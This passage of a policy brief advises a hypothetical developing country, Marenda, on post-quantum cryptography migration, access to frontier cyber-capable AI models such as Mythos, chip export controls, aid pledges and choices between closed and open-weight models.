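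The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers also favour acting early. Their brief, UNU's *Quantum Computing*, warns that without common norms and fair access, advances could deepen inequality and increase security risks. Richer states are already acting. The European Commission has proposed a Quantum Act, and *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European researchers and companies broadly supported it but wanted more attention to materials and components. Foreign governments had to adapt to the EU AI Act after Europe had finished it, but they can read the Quantum Act proposal while the European Parliament and member states can still change it.

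The argument for waiting is that people often guess wrongly about new technologies. In *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance*, Huizing Lemstra and Propp (2026) warn against deriving rules from what quantum machines could do in theory, or assuming that everyone will adopt them. They also conclude that the problems quantum technologies raise don't show that existing forms of governance are inadequate. Detailed rules on, say, quantum-enhanced AI would regulate something that hardly exists, and a small delegation could waste years on them.

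Huizing Lemstra and Propp suggest governing access to quantum computing, including prices and the sharing of machine time, more than ownership of the machines. This approach doesn't depend on forecasts, because whatever quantum computers turn out to be good for, somebody will decide who may use them and when to cut off their access. Huizing Lemstra and Propp have future quantum networks in mind, but the idea already applies to a university that rents time from a foreign company.

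LMICs would do well to press for rules on access, export licences and patents in standards now, and to leave rules on particular uses until there are customers to ask. Marenda could adapt its second aim, on notice before a supplier withdraws, for the next meeting in Geneva:

> A company that rents quantum computing time to a public university abroad should give the university 180 days' notice before ending its access, except in an emergency. The government that controls the company's exports should do the same.

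The words about the government matter most, because the company can't promise that export rules will stay the same. The US government would almost certainly want a wider national security exception. Marenda could accept that if its researchers had 30 days to retrieve their data and finish the calculations they had already paid for.

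## Protecting data against quantum code-breaking

If a foreign quantum computer could read or forge the payment messages of Marenda's banks, it would do far more harm than a month without rented quantum computing time, which the country's universities could manage. Funders of the encryption help in Marenda's brief will want to know what needs replacing, how soon and at what cost.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

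Before two computers can exchange private data over the internet, they have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. A bank publishes one number, its public key, and keeps a related number, the private key, to itself. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. This product can be 617 digits long (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a useful time.

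In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that could factor numbers by looking for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, the algorithm can start with a smaller number such as 7. Dividing 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the remainders repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. Some starting numbers fail, but a few tries are usually enough.

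For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A large quantum computer could make the amplitudes of the wrong cycle lengths cancel out and leave the right one. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the newer method behind most secure web connections.

Digital signatures rely on the same mathematics. A software company signs an update with its private key, and a phone checks the signature with the public key. Anyone who could work out the private key could sign a malicious update, and the phone would install it.

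Attackers can record and store encrypted traffic, including the exchange that set up the key, before a quantum computer able to break the encryption exists. Such a computer could later recover the key and decrypt the rest. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, points out that nobody can upgrade the encryption on data that an attacker has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

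Post-quantum cryptography replaces the methods for agreeing on keys and for signing. The two main standards are ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures (Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The methods used to encrypt data once both sides have a key can stay, because quantum computers threaten them much less and longer keys make up for the difference.

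### When the machine may exist

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break the public-key encryption now in use, but estimates of how large it must be have fallen sharply. In 2012, researchers thought breaking a standard RSA key would take a billion qubits. According to Membrey, the estimate fell to 20 million in 2019 and under one million in 2025, while the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits.

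In October 2026 the French company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 "cat qubits" could do it in three days (Ivezic 2026, *Alice & Bob*). Cat qubits have built-in protection against one of the two main kinds of error, so a machine needs fewer of them, and the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The company makes cat qubits, so it has a reason to favour a low estimate.

Forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption vary widely. According to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in April 2026 that hardware experts now expected such a machine by around 2029. Experts in this year's Global Risk Institute survey put the chance of one within ten years at between 28% and 49% on average, the highest in the survey's history, which still leaves at least an even chance that it will take longer. A government can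 reasonably plan on having ten years and check what would happen if it had only three.

### The discoveries of December 2026

Two pieces of news in one week made planning harder, and press coverage often ran them together.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its unreleased Claude models found the attack, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The attack's running time grows much more slowly than expected with one measure of a lattice's size, but still exponentially with another, the rank. It therefore beats older attacks only on versions far larger than anyone uses. Aaronson, whom Tsai quotes, thinks the attack's importance may depend on whether someone can improve how its running time grows with the rank.

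Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and didn't name the methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's.

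The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda examined the list of methods that the NSA told operators to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from it that an attack that runs on ordinary computers has probably weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many web connections. No agency has confirmed this. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

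The British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Most LMICs have no such channel and, like Valsorda, must rely on hints in a public document. Marenda could ask for a rule requiring agencies with such information to warn other countries' computer emergency teams. The NSA might refuse to share details but agree to tell all the teams, on the same day, which methods to replace first.

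None of this is a reason to wait for better standards. The NSA still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A hybrid connection combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both to read the data.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian researcher Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether data are at risk. Data are exposed if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it will take to change the systems that carry them, and Z is the number of years until the machine exists. Murphy (2026), in *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a United Nations University brief, gives clear examples at both ends. A draft budget is sensitive only until the government publishes it, while people want their health records to stay private for life.

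The next table applies the test to two kinds of data in Marenda, using invented numbers. The last column shows how many years of future traffic an attacker could read while it was still sensitive, either by recording it and decrypting it later or, once a code-breaking quantum computer existed, by decrypting it as it was sent.

| Data | X | Y | Z | X + Y | Exposed? | Years of traffic exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
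| Payment records, no aid | 3 | 12 | 10 | 15 | Yes | 5 |
| Payment records, with aid | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | No | 0 |
| Health records, no aid | 50 | 12 | 10 | 62 | Yes | 12 |
| Health records, with aid | 50 | 6 | 10 | 56 | Yes | 6 |
| Payment records, with aid, early machine | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Yes | 6 |

Without aid, payment records sent before year 7 are safe because they stop being sensitive before the code-breaking quantum computer arrives in year 10, but those sent between year 7 and the end of the migration in year 12 are exposed. If aid cuts the migration to six years, no payment records are exposed.

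Health records fail the test either way, but aid would still help protect them, because finishing in six years instead of 12 halves the future traffic at risk. In the meantime, Marenda can also send fewer of these records over the internet, and its refusal to store them abroad already helps.

The true value of Z is unknown, so a ministry should test the inequality with several values. The inequality also assumes that someone has copied the data and will make the effort to decrypt them. If each key took three days, one machine could break about 120 keys a year, and its owner would probably target foreign ministries and central banks before ordinary shoppers.

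### A separate test for signatures

The danger with signatures is forgery, which nobody can carry out this way until the machine exists. Stealing a signature today gains an attacker nothing, because signatures aren't secret. X therefore drops out, and the test becomes whether Y is greater than Z. In the example, a 12-year migration would leave Marenda open to forgery for two years, while a six-year migration would finish with four years to spare.

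Y is harder to shorten for signatures than for encryption. A new encryption method protects a connection as soon as both ends use it, but a new signature method doesn't protect a system until every device rejects the old one, because a forger can use any method that still works. If Marenda buys electricity meters in 2027 that last 15 years and can't switch to a new method, they will accept forged commands from the time a code-breaking quantum computer arrives until 2042.

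Documents that people rely on for decades, such as land titles, also need protection, because a forger with a quantum computer could produce a title that appears to date from 2026. The registry can prevent this by re-signing its genuine records with a post-quantum method before such a computer exists.

If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, attackers may be able to forge digital signatures without a quantum computer. He still puts encryption first, but now regards signatures as urgent too.

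### The migration, step by step

1. **Inventory.** List every system that uses public-key cryptography, with the method, the supplier and whether the supplier can update it. The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for several methods that are common on websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Marenda can add these columns to its map of foreign suppliers. The finished list would also tell an attacker where to begin, so few people should see it.

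2. **Ranking by risk.** Apply Mosca's test to data and the separate test to signatures, then ask what a failure would do. A payment system that passes narrowly may deserve attention before a staff directory that fails. Equipment that nobody can update needs an early decision, because replacing it takes longest.

3. **Procurement rules.** Require new systems to support the post-quantum standards and to let the buyer change methods later without replacing the equipment. Specialists call this ability cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the migration, because cryptography is changing faster than organisations are used to. A ministry can write this rule before it finishes the inventory, and the rule stops the problem from growing.

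4. **Staff training.** Engineers need to configure and test the new methods, but don't need to understand the lattice mathematics. Training should start before the main replacement work, or contractors will make all the decisions.

5. **Replacement.** Start with encrypted connections, where hybrid methods are already widely available. Signatures follow as suppliers become ready. Valsorda reads the NSA's guidance as allowing longer RSA keys or larger elliptic curves as a stopgap, though a quantum computer would break both.

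6. **Testing.** Post-quantum keys and signatures are much longer. An ML-DSA signature of the middle size takes up 3,309 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve one, and some older equipment drops messages that large. Engineers should test over slow rural connections, check that systems really refuse the old methods, and practise switching to a different one.

Governments that start later can copy much of this work. In October, the US standards agency NIST published a guide to planning a migration to post-quantum encryption, according to *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026). *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that American agencies must submit migration plans and replace their systems in phases.

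### Deadlines and costs in rich countries

| Government | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems |
| United States | 2030, brought forward from 2035 | Federal agencies' migration |
| European Union | 2030 | High-priority systems |
| European Union | 2035 | Medium-risk systems |
| Britain | End of 2030 | Highest-priority systems |

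The American dates come from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Qtonic Quantum's *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, a company press release, gives two dates, 2030 and 2031, for the government's most important systems. Murphy gives the European dates, and Martin gives the British one.

In July 2024 the White House estimated that the federal government's migration would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. It made the estimate before the deadline moved to 2030, and the shorter schedule will probably raise the cost.

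The result of scaling this figure to another country depends heavily on the method. The figure comes to about $21 per American, which would mean $650 million for Marenda's 31 million people. It is also about 0.024% of US national income. If Marenda's income were $2,000 per person, the same share would be $15 million. The first estimate is more than 40 times the second, and neither is based on what Marenda has to replace.

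A poorer government may run fewer computer systems, which lowers the cost of moving to quantum-resistant encryption. But it buys equipment at world prices, often keeps it long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, and may have to hire specialists from abroad while rich countries are competing for them. The number of old systems that only one contractor understands affects the cost more than wages do.

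The deadlines don't transfer directly either, because they are targets set by governments that have already hired staff and set aside money. A country that starts later with fewer engineers may not be able to meet them. Marenda's banks may still have to follow them if European or American banks refuse connections that use the old methods.

### Three options for countries without help

Murphy argues that LMICs without outside support face three options, all of them bad:

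- accept that attackers with quantum computers can get in
- take critical systems off the internet
- cut other state functions to pay for the migration

The last is especially hard on countries in debt. Murphy cites a World Bank finding that half the people in the 22 most indebted countries can't afford the minimum diet needed for lasting health.

The list leaves out the protection that users get for free. Martin reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Caballar (2026) reports in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* that Cloudflare, a company that carries about a quarter of internet traffic, set out to upgrade the internet's default cryptography. Free open-source programs also support the new methods, including OpenSSH, which administrators everywhere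 use to control servers. A clinic in Marenda with a current browser and a large cloud provider may already be protected.

The British figure overstates how well systems are protected, though. It measures traffic, much of which is video from a few large companies, and a national payment system is a tiny part of any country's traffic. It also covers only encryption, not signatures. Marenda's share is probably lower, because more people there use old phones that no longer receive updates.

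Even when the new software is free, someone has to install it in a land registry system that a local contractor wrote in 2009, and a payment terminal whose maker has closed will get no updates. Otto quotes a security executive who expects the greatest difficulty in critical infrastructure and in organisations short of money and staff. Murphy's options are thus too bleak for everyday web use but fairly accurate for custom-built state systems and old equipment. Even for these, a government can combine the options. For example, it may be sensible to disconnect a water pump from the internet, but not the tax office.

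Countries can reduce the remaining work by sharing it. If Marenda and its four allies use the same open-source payment software, one team can adapt it and all five countries can test the adapted version. Each country would still need its own engineers to install it.

### What aid should pay for first

Murphy puts risk audits first, then training, then money for the migration, because nobody can estimate staff or costs without an audit. The numbers for Marenda support this order. Six local engineers would cost $135,000 for nine months at the salary of Marenda's standards engineer. Another $150,000 for outside specialists would bring the cost of the audit to $285,000, about 2% of the lower of the two migration estimates. The audit would replace both estimates with one based on real systems.

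The country should install available updates and change the procurement rules without waiting for the audit, because both steps cost little and every year of delay adds equipment that somebody will have to replace. A donor should ask only for a summary of the inventory, since a leaked copy of the full inventory would expose every weak system in the government.

Help with audits and training has been slow to appear. In 2023, the researchers Mishra and Nair proposed that USAID, the American aid agency, develop audit methods and a global task force. The US government closed USAID in 2025, which supports Murphy's warning that aid from a single country depends on that country's domestic politics. The Africa Quantum Consortium has published a plan for training in Africa, and Murphy sees the plan as a model for other regions.

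There appears to be no international fund for migration to post-quantum cryptography, and international organisations are still discussing the issue. ITU's *Advancing Quantum Safe Transitions* (2026) describes a 45-minute session that ITU and UNESCO held in July with DepHUB, a South African think tank, to contribute to a policy brief. It mentions no money for migration. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies promised to support organisations and governments, but named no country or sum.

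Given the companies' promise, Marenda could now ask them for a list of which products in its payment system will receive post-quantum updates, by what date and for how long, including older versions. For the September 2027 review, it could make its quantum aim as specific as its others by stating that a named funder will pay for audits of the payment system and the land registry by March 2028 and train eight engineers to maintain both systems. If the funder will pay for only one audit, it should be of the payment system.

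## Obtaining expertise, computing power and access to frontier models

The eight engineers in Marenda's quantum request would look after the country's encryption. They could not tell a minister whether a developer's account of a runaway AI agent was true, or write a contract that makes the developer pay for the damage. For that, the country needs model testers, lawyers, secure computers, permission to run tests and good records of past failures, but not its own frontier model.

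### A small team and what it costs

The table shows the smallest team that would probably be useful to Marenda. The salary is the same as the standards engineer's, and the other prices are invented.

| Resource | Use in negotiating and enforcing rules | Smallest useful version | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Check developers' claims, and test a model before a ministry buys it | Three engineers | $90,000 |
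| Lawyers | Write clauses and contracts, and act when a company breaks them | Two | $60,000 |
| Secure computing | Run tests on tax or health records without sending them abroad | One small server, cut off from the internet | $40,000 |
| Access for testing | Try the models that ministries and banks actually use | Paid use of three closed models | $20,000 |
| Incident data | Show other governments how often a harm occurs | One official who keeps a register | $30,000 |
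| **Total** | | | **$240,000** |

Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, about 4,000 times what this team costs.

There is no reliable count of evaluators or technology lawyers by country, so the available figures measure the gap in expertise only indirectly. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide. About 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or a draft of one by July 2025. In the same year, University of Oxford researchers found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. Regulators in other countries can rent computing time abroad, but not for tests on records that must legally stay in the country.

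Even a country with many universities can fail to check what an AI system produces. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) refers to a scandal in which South African officials drafted policy with an AI system whose output included fabricated material. South Africa has plenty of people who could have caught the errors, so the officials may not have asked them.

Incident data is the easiest item to start on, because one official can collect it without special equipment or a developer's permission. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it will miss an attack on a Marendan bank that no newspaper covers. A national register should record the date, the system, the loss, the AI model if known, and how the country found out. If developers reported two of 30 incidents and the country discovered the other 28 itself, its delegation would have a strong argument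 for requiring developers to report incidents.

### The first users of Mythos

Access for testing is the hardest item to buy, because the seller may refuse. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that let selected organisations use the model for cyber defence. All 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

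The security reason for the restriction was that attackers can use the same skills as defenders. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, so the restriction could only delay wider access to these capabilities. The first partners used part of that delay to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

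There is a good argument for giving the model first to the companies that maintain widely used software. If everyone had received it on the same day, criminals could have used it to look for flaws in Windows before Microsoft had fixed them. People outside the programme also benefit from the fixes. For example, a clinic in Marenda becomes safer when it updates its browser to fix flaws found by a scan in California.

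None of the first partners, however, had a reason to examine custom-built software such as the land registry system that a Marendan contractor wrote in 2009. Small countries were also at a disadvantage because of their size. Anthropic estimated that for most partners in the programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, and even a complete failure of Marenda's payment system would affect far fewer people.

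In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of 15 countries, of which India is the only LMIC. Anthropic said that most of the new partners provided critical infrastructure to many other countries. This arrangement helps those countries but gives their governments no say over what the partners examine first.

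### How other governments responded

Some of the earliest complaints came from rich countries. In April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions should have access" to such technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Nagel was concerned about competition as well as security, since a bank that can find its own flaws has an advantage over one that can't. The European Union negotiated for weeks and received an offer of access in early June.

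Financial regulators asked instead for a briefing, which a company can give without handing over its model. At the request of the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries and central banks, on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) points out that South Africa has seats on the board. Brazil, India and Indonesia do too. Marenda does not, but the board also runs regional groups for non-members, and Marenda's central bank could ask for a briefing through the African one.

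Some Indian organisations were due to join the programme, yet Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reports that the country's banks were not allowed to use the model. A bank that lets a foreign company's model search its code may reveal its weaknesses to that company. Before asking for access, a government therefore has to decide which of its systems a foreign model may examine.

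Elsewhere, most of the reaction came from commentators. Index.vn quotes Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, who called the episode a "policy wake-up call" for governments.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and Fable 5. Anthropic sells Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

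| Date in 2026 | What changed | Position of an organisation in an LMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | It lost Fable 5 overnight |
| 26 June | The US government cleared Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations | It still had neither model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide after the government lifted its order | It could buy Fable 5 again |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.1 | It could apply |
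| 30 November | American public-sector security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 on a dedicated US government cloud | It could not use that service |

Over 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Fatimah (2026) notes in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that only American firms would get it. Techzine reported that some members of Project Glasswing had kept access to the older preview throughout.

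Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. If Marenda's tax office had relied on it, the interruption would have lasted about nine times as long as the two days the office can manage. The office might not have known it was at risk, because a contractor's product could also fail if it used the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order can reach any tool that passes requests to a controlled model.

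Europe's experience shows the limits of negotiating with a company. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts how the European Union lost its offer of access within days because of the order. The EU could not prevent this even with a market of 450 million people, and a smaller country would have even less chance. In Senegal, Mohamet's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) called the order a signal that Africa could no longer ignore.

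Chatham House criticises the US government for changing its mind so often, and argues that shutting out allied countries and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a shared crisis. It also expects that G7 talk of a "trusted partners" scheme will increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. An LMIC that wants to join such a scheme would need to show that it can keep a model secure, which is another reason to build the small team first.

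### Delays before release

In an executive order of 2 June, the United States also asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

A delay of this kind partly benefits LMICs because it also keeps a new model away from criminals. How much it harms them depends on who can use the model in the meantime. The best open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones at cybersecurity tasks, so defenders have roughly that long to work with a new closed model before attackers can download something similar. If American companies start at once and everyone else waits 30 days, a bank in Marenda loses about a seventh of its time to prepare. A fair rule would let emergency teams in other countries start on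 the same day as the first American partners.

### Applying for access since October

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The change was larger for foreign users than for American ones because Mythos 5.1 had previously been open only to some verified organisations in the United States, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

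The lowest level covers monitoring, responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply for it too. Testing a system by attacking it requires the next level, which is only for organisations. Applicants have to prove their identity, meet security requirements that get stricter with each level and let Anthropic retain data from their use. Those at the lowest level must also switch to phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Marenda's emergency team could probably meet these conditions, but the country's data protection commissioner should read the retention rules before the team applies.

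Price is no longer much of an obstacle. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 and $40 for the version released in November, a fall of 68%. If checking the land registry's code meant reading 200 million tokens and writing 10 million, it would have cost $6,250 in April and would cost $2,000 now.

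Fixing software flaws takes far more work than finding them. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that some members of the company's earlier programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But the company had already written in June that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A ministry with one programmer might receive a list of 300 flaws and fix only ten before the list leaked. It should request scans only of systems it has the staff to repair.

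Anthropic also offers free regular scans to open-source projects. If Marenda and its four allies build their payment systems on the same open-source software, its maintainers could apply on behalf of all five. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million to help secure open-source software. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this money as usage credits, not cash.

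Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though some researchers want an international body to decide. The best evidence of wider access would be the number of applicants from low- and middle-income countries that the company accepts and how long they wait.

### Chip export controls

A country that can't depend on a closed model may want to run an open one, which requires chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries, mainly to stop the chips from reaching China through a third country. The extension covered Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Vietnam, but not most of sub-Saharan Africa. The broader limits of January 2025, which the United States later dropped, would have covered nearly every LMIC but exempted small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

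These limits were aimed at buyers who want thousands of chips. Marenda could run a large open-weight model on eight or 16, so a cap would hardly affect it. A licence requirement could still delay delivery by months, and a supplier may not bother with the paperwork for a small customer. Because the rules change often, a ministry should, before paying a deposit, get written confirmation that the seller has any licence it needs.

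### Pledges and payments

The largest offers of help are the ones with the least money behind them.

| Offer | Amount promised | Conditions | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund for AI, with a network of training centres | Target of $3 billion | Depends on voluntary donations | No known payments |
| China's training places | 5,000 over five years | Open to developing countries; no public list of courses | Announced in July 2026, with no count so far |
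| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Would combine public, private and charitable money | No known payments |
| World Bank digital programme for eastern and southern Africa | $2.48 billion over eight years | Mostly loans, and each country must agree on a project | Paid in instalments as projects advance |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits, plus $4 million in donations | Credits buy only Anthropic's models, for partners it approves | Partners have used the model |
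| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | $50 million for 1,000 African clinics by 2028 | Health care only, starting in Rwanda | Cash and technology combined, so the cash share is unclear |

The UN secretary-general set the $3 billion target for the UN fund in February 2026. Voluntary financing still did not exist five months later, when the G77 asked for it in Geneva.

China's pledge is small but specific. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China divided the 5,000 training places equally among the other LMICs, each would get about 39 over five years, or fewer than eight a year. Marenda wants to train 40 incident responders by the end of 2028, and an equal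 share would cover roughly half of them by then if the courses taught incident response.

Development banks are the most dependable source of large sums, because they sign contracts and publish what they have paid out. But their loans add to a country's debt, and the World Bank programme is mainly about internet access and digital public services. An eligible country could still use it. A tenth of one per cent of $2.48 billion would pay for Marenda's team of evaluators and lawyers for ten years, so the finance ministry could ask to include the team in a larger digital project. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a newer initiative to raise up to $10 billion for AI by 2035, though this is also a target rather than a budget.

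Company credits arrive quickly but are worth less than they appear. A $1 million credit costs the company less than $1 million to provide, can't be used to pay salaries, and encourages the recipient to build its systems around one supplier. Credits are most useful for a task with a defined end, such as a single search for flaws.

To check whether a funder has paid out money or only pledged it, an official can ask the funder to name one country that has received money, with the amount and the date. If the funder can't, the official's country should leave the offer out of its budget.

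### Three routes to a model

Suppose Marenda's public services send two million requests a year to an AI model, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The table compares three ways of meeting that need, using Fable 5.2's prices for the closed model and invented prices for everything else.

| Route | What it includes | Marenda's cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access to a closed model | 6 billion tokens in and 1 billion out | $88,000 |
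| Open-weight model on a national server | A $400,000 server that lasts four years, $30,000 for power and hosting, and two engineers | $190,000 |
| Open-weight model on shared regional computing | Two such servers, $60,000 for power and hosting, three engineers and $50,000 for secure connections, divided among five countries | $80,000 |

The national server costs less than the closed model only if it handles more than about 4.3 million requests a year. Many routine tasks don't need the strongest model, and using a cheaper closed model for them would raise that threshold, so cost alone rarely justifies a national server.

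A contract for closed models gives a country access to the strongest models and requires the fewest staff, but it also leaves the country exposed to decisions made abroad. Until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use Claude. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how they got round the block with software that hid their location. The digital ministry then announced that Claude was available after "official outreach" to Anthropic, but neither side disclosed the terms. The case suggests that asking can work, but other governments can't learn from it what to offer. A country that published its agreement would help the next one negotiate.

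The contract should require the company to give notice before it withdraws a model, help with the move to another, and provide a refund for lost service. These terms would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a company has to obey its own government, but they would have covered part of the cost of the disruption.

**Open-weight models.** A country can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own server, where nobody else can switch it off, so the June order would not have affected it. The country still depends on foreign chips, and on the developer for new versions, which may not be open. The best of these models are Chinese, and some American or European partners may object to their use in sensitive systems. Evaluators should test any such model before a ministry uses it, because downloading a model doesn't reveal how it behaves. A country can also rent an open-weight model from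 a hosting company, which saves the cost of a server. If one host withdraws, another can run the same model.

**Shared computing.** Sharing lowers the cost most, but it replaces some dependence on Washington with dependence on a neighbour. The partners need to agree in advance on how much time each gets, whose law protects the data and what happens if the host country's government changes. In Europe, 11 countries and an EU body share the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, and each receives computing time roughly in line with what it paid. These are all high-income countries with good connections, which many neighbouring African countries lack. An LMIC can also share computing within its own borders. By late 2025, India's government had made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian researchers and companies for under a dollar an hour each.

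Marenda would do best to buy a closed model for everyday work and keep an open-weight one ready on a server shared with its allies. Its share of the server adds $80,000 a year to the $88,000 contract. The tax office could then switch to the open-weight model within the two days it has, if its engineers practise the switch every few months.

### Spending on adoption or on independence

The Center for Global Development argues that indebted governments should concentrate on adopting AI. It adds that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly, so a subsidy for a national AI company may cost much more than expected. It costs less to improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) likewise examines factors other than technical capability that help or hinder adoption in the Global South.

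Advocates of technological independence reply that a country that only adopts technology built elsewhere will stay dependent. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence and describes projects that give people more control over AI. Moloto reports warnings that Africa risks "technological subjugation". The June order is the best evidence for this view, because the customers who lost Fable 5 had done what advocates of adoption recommend.

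That evidence supports having a fallback, which Marenda can afford, but it doesn't support training a frontier model. If Marenda's income is $2,000 per person, a $1 billion training run would take 1.6% of one year's national income, and the model would probably be out of date soon after it was finished. Adapting an open-weight model to Marenda's languages would cost far less and give its engineers useful practice.

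The two sides disagree most about spending between these extremes, such as a national data centre. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) considers access to frontier AI together with institutional capacity. Both matter here, because a government that owns the building but has nobody who can test a model or enforce a contract will still have to accept what its suppliers tell it. Marenda should hire the evaluators and lawyers first, and have them check the business case for the data centre.

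## Choosing existing bodies to host international frameworks

Before Marenda's evaluators could check a developer's account of a runaway agent, the developer would need somewhere to send it. A host body is an existing international organisation that keeps the list of contacts, runs the meetings and pays the staff for a new framework. Governments often argue about which organisation to choose before they have agreed on what it would do.

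### Six jobs and what each requires

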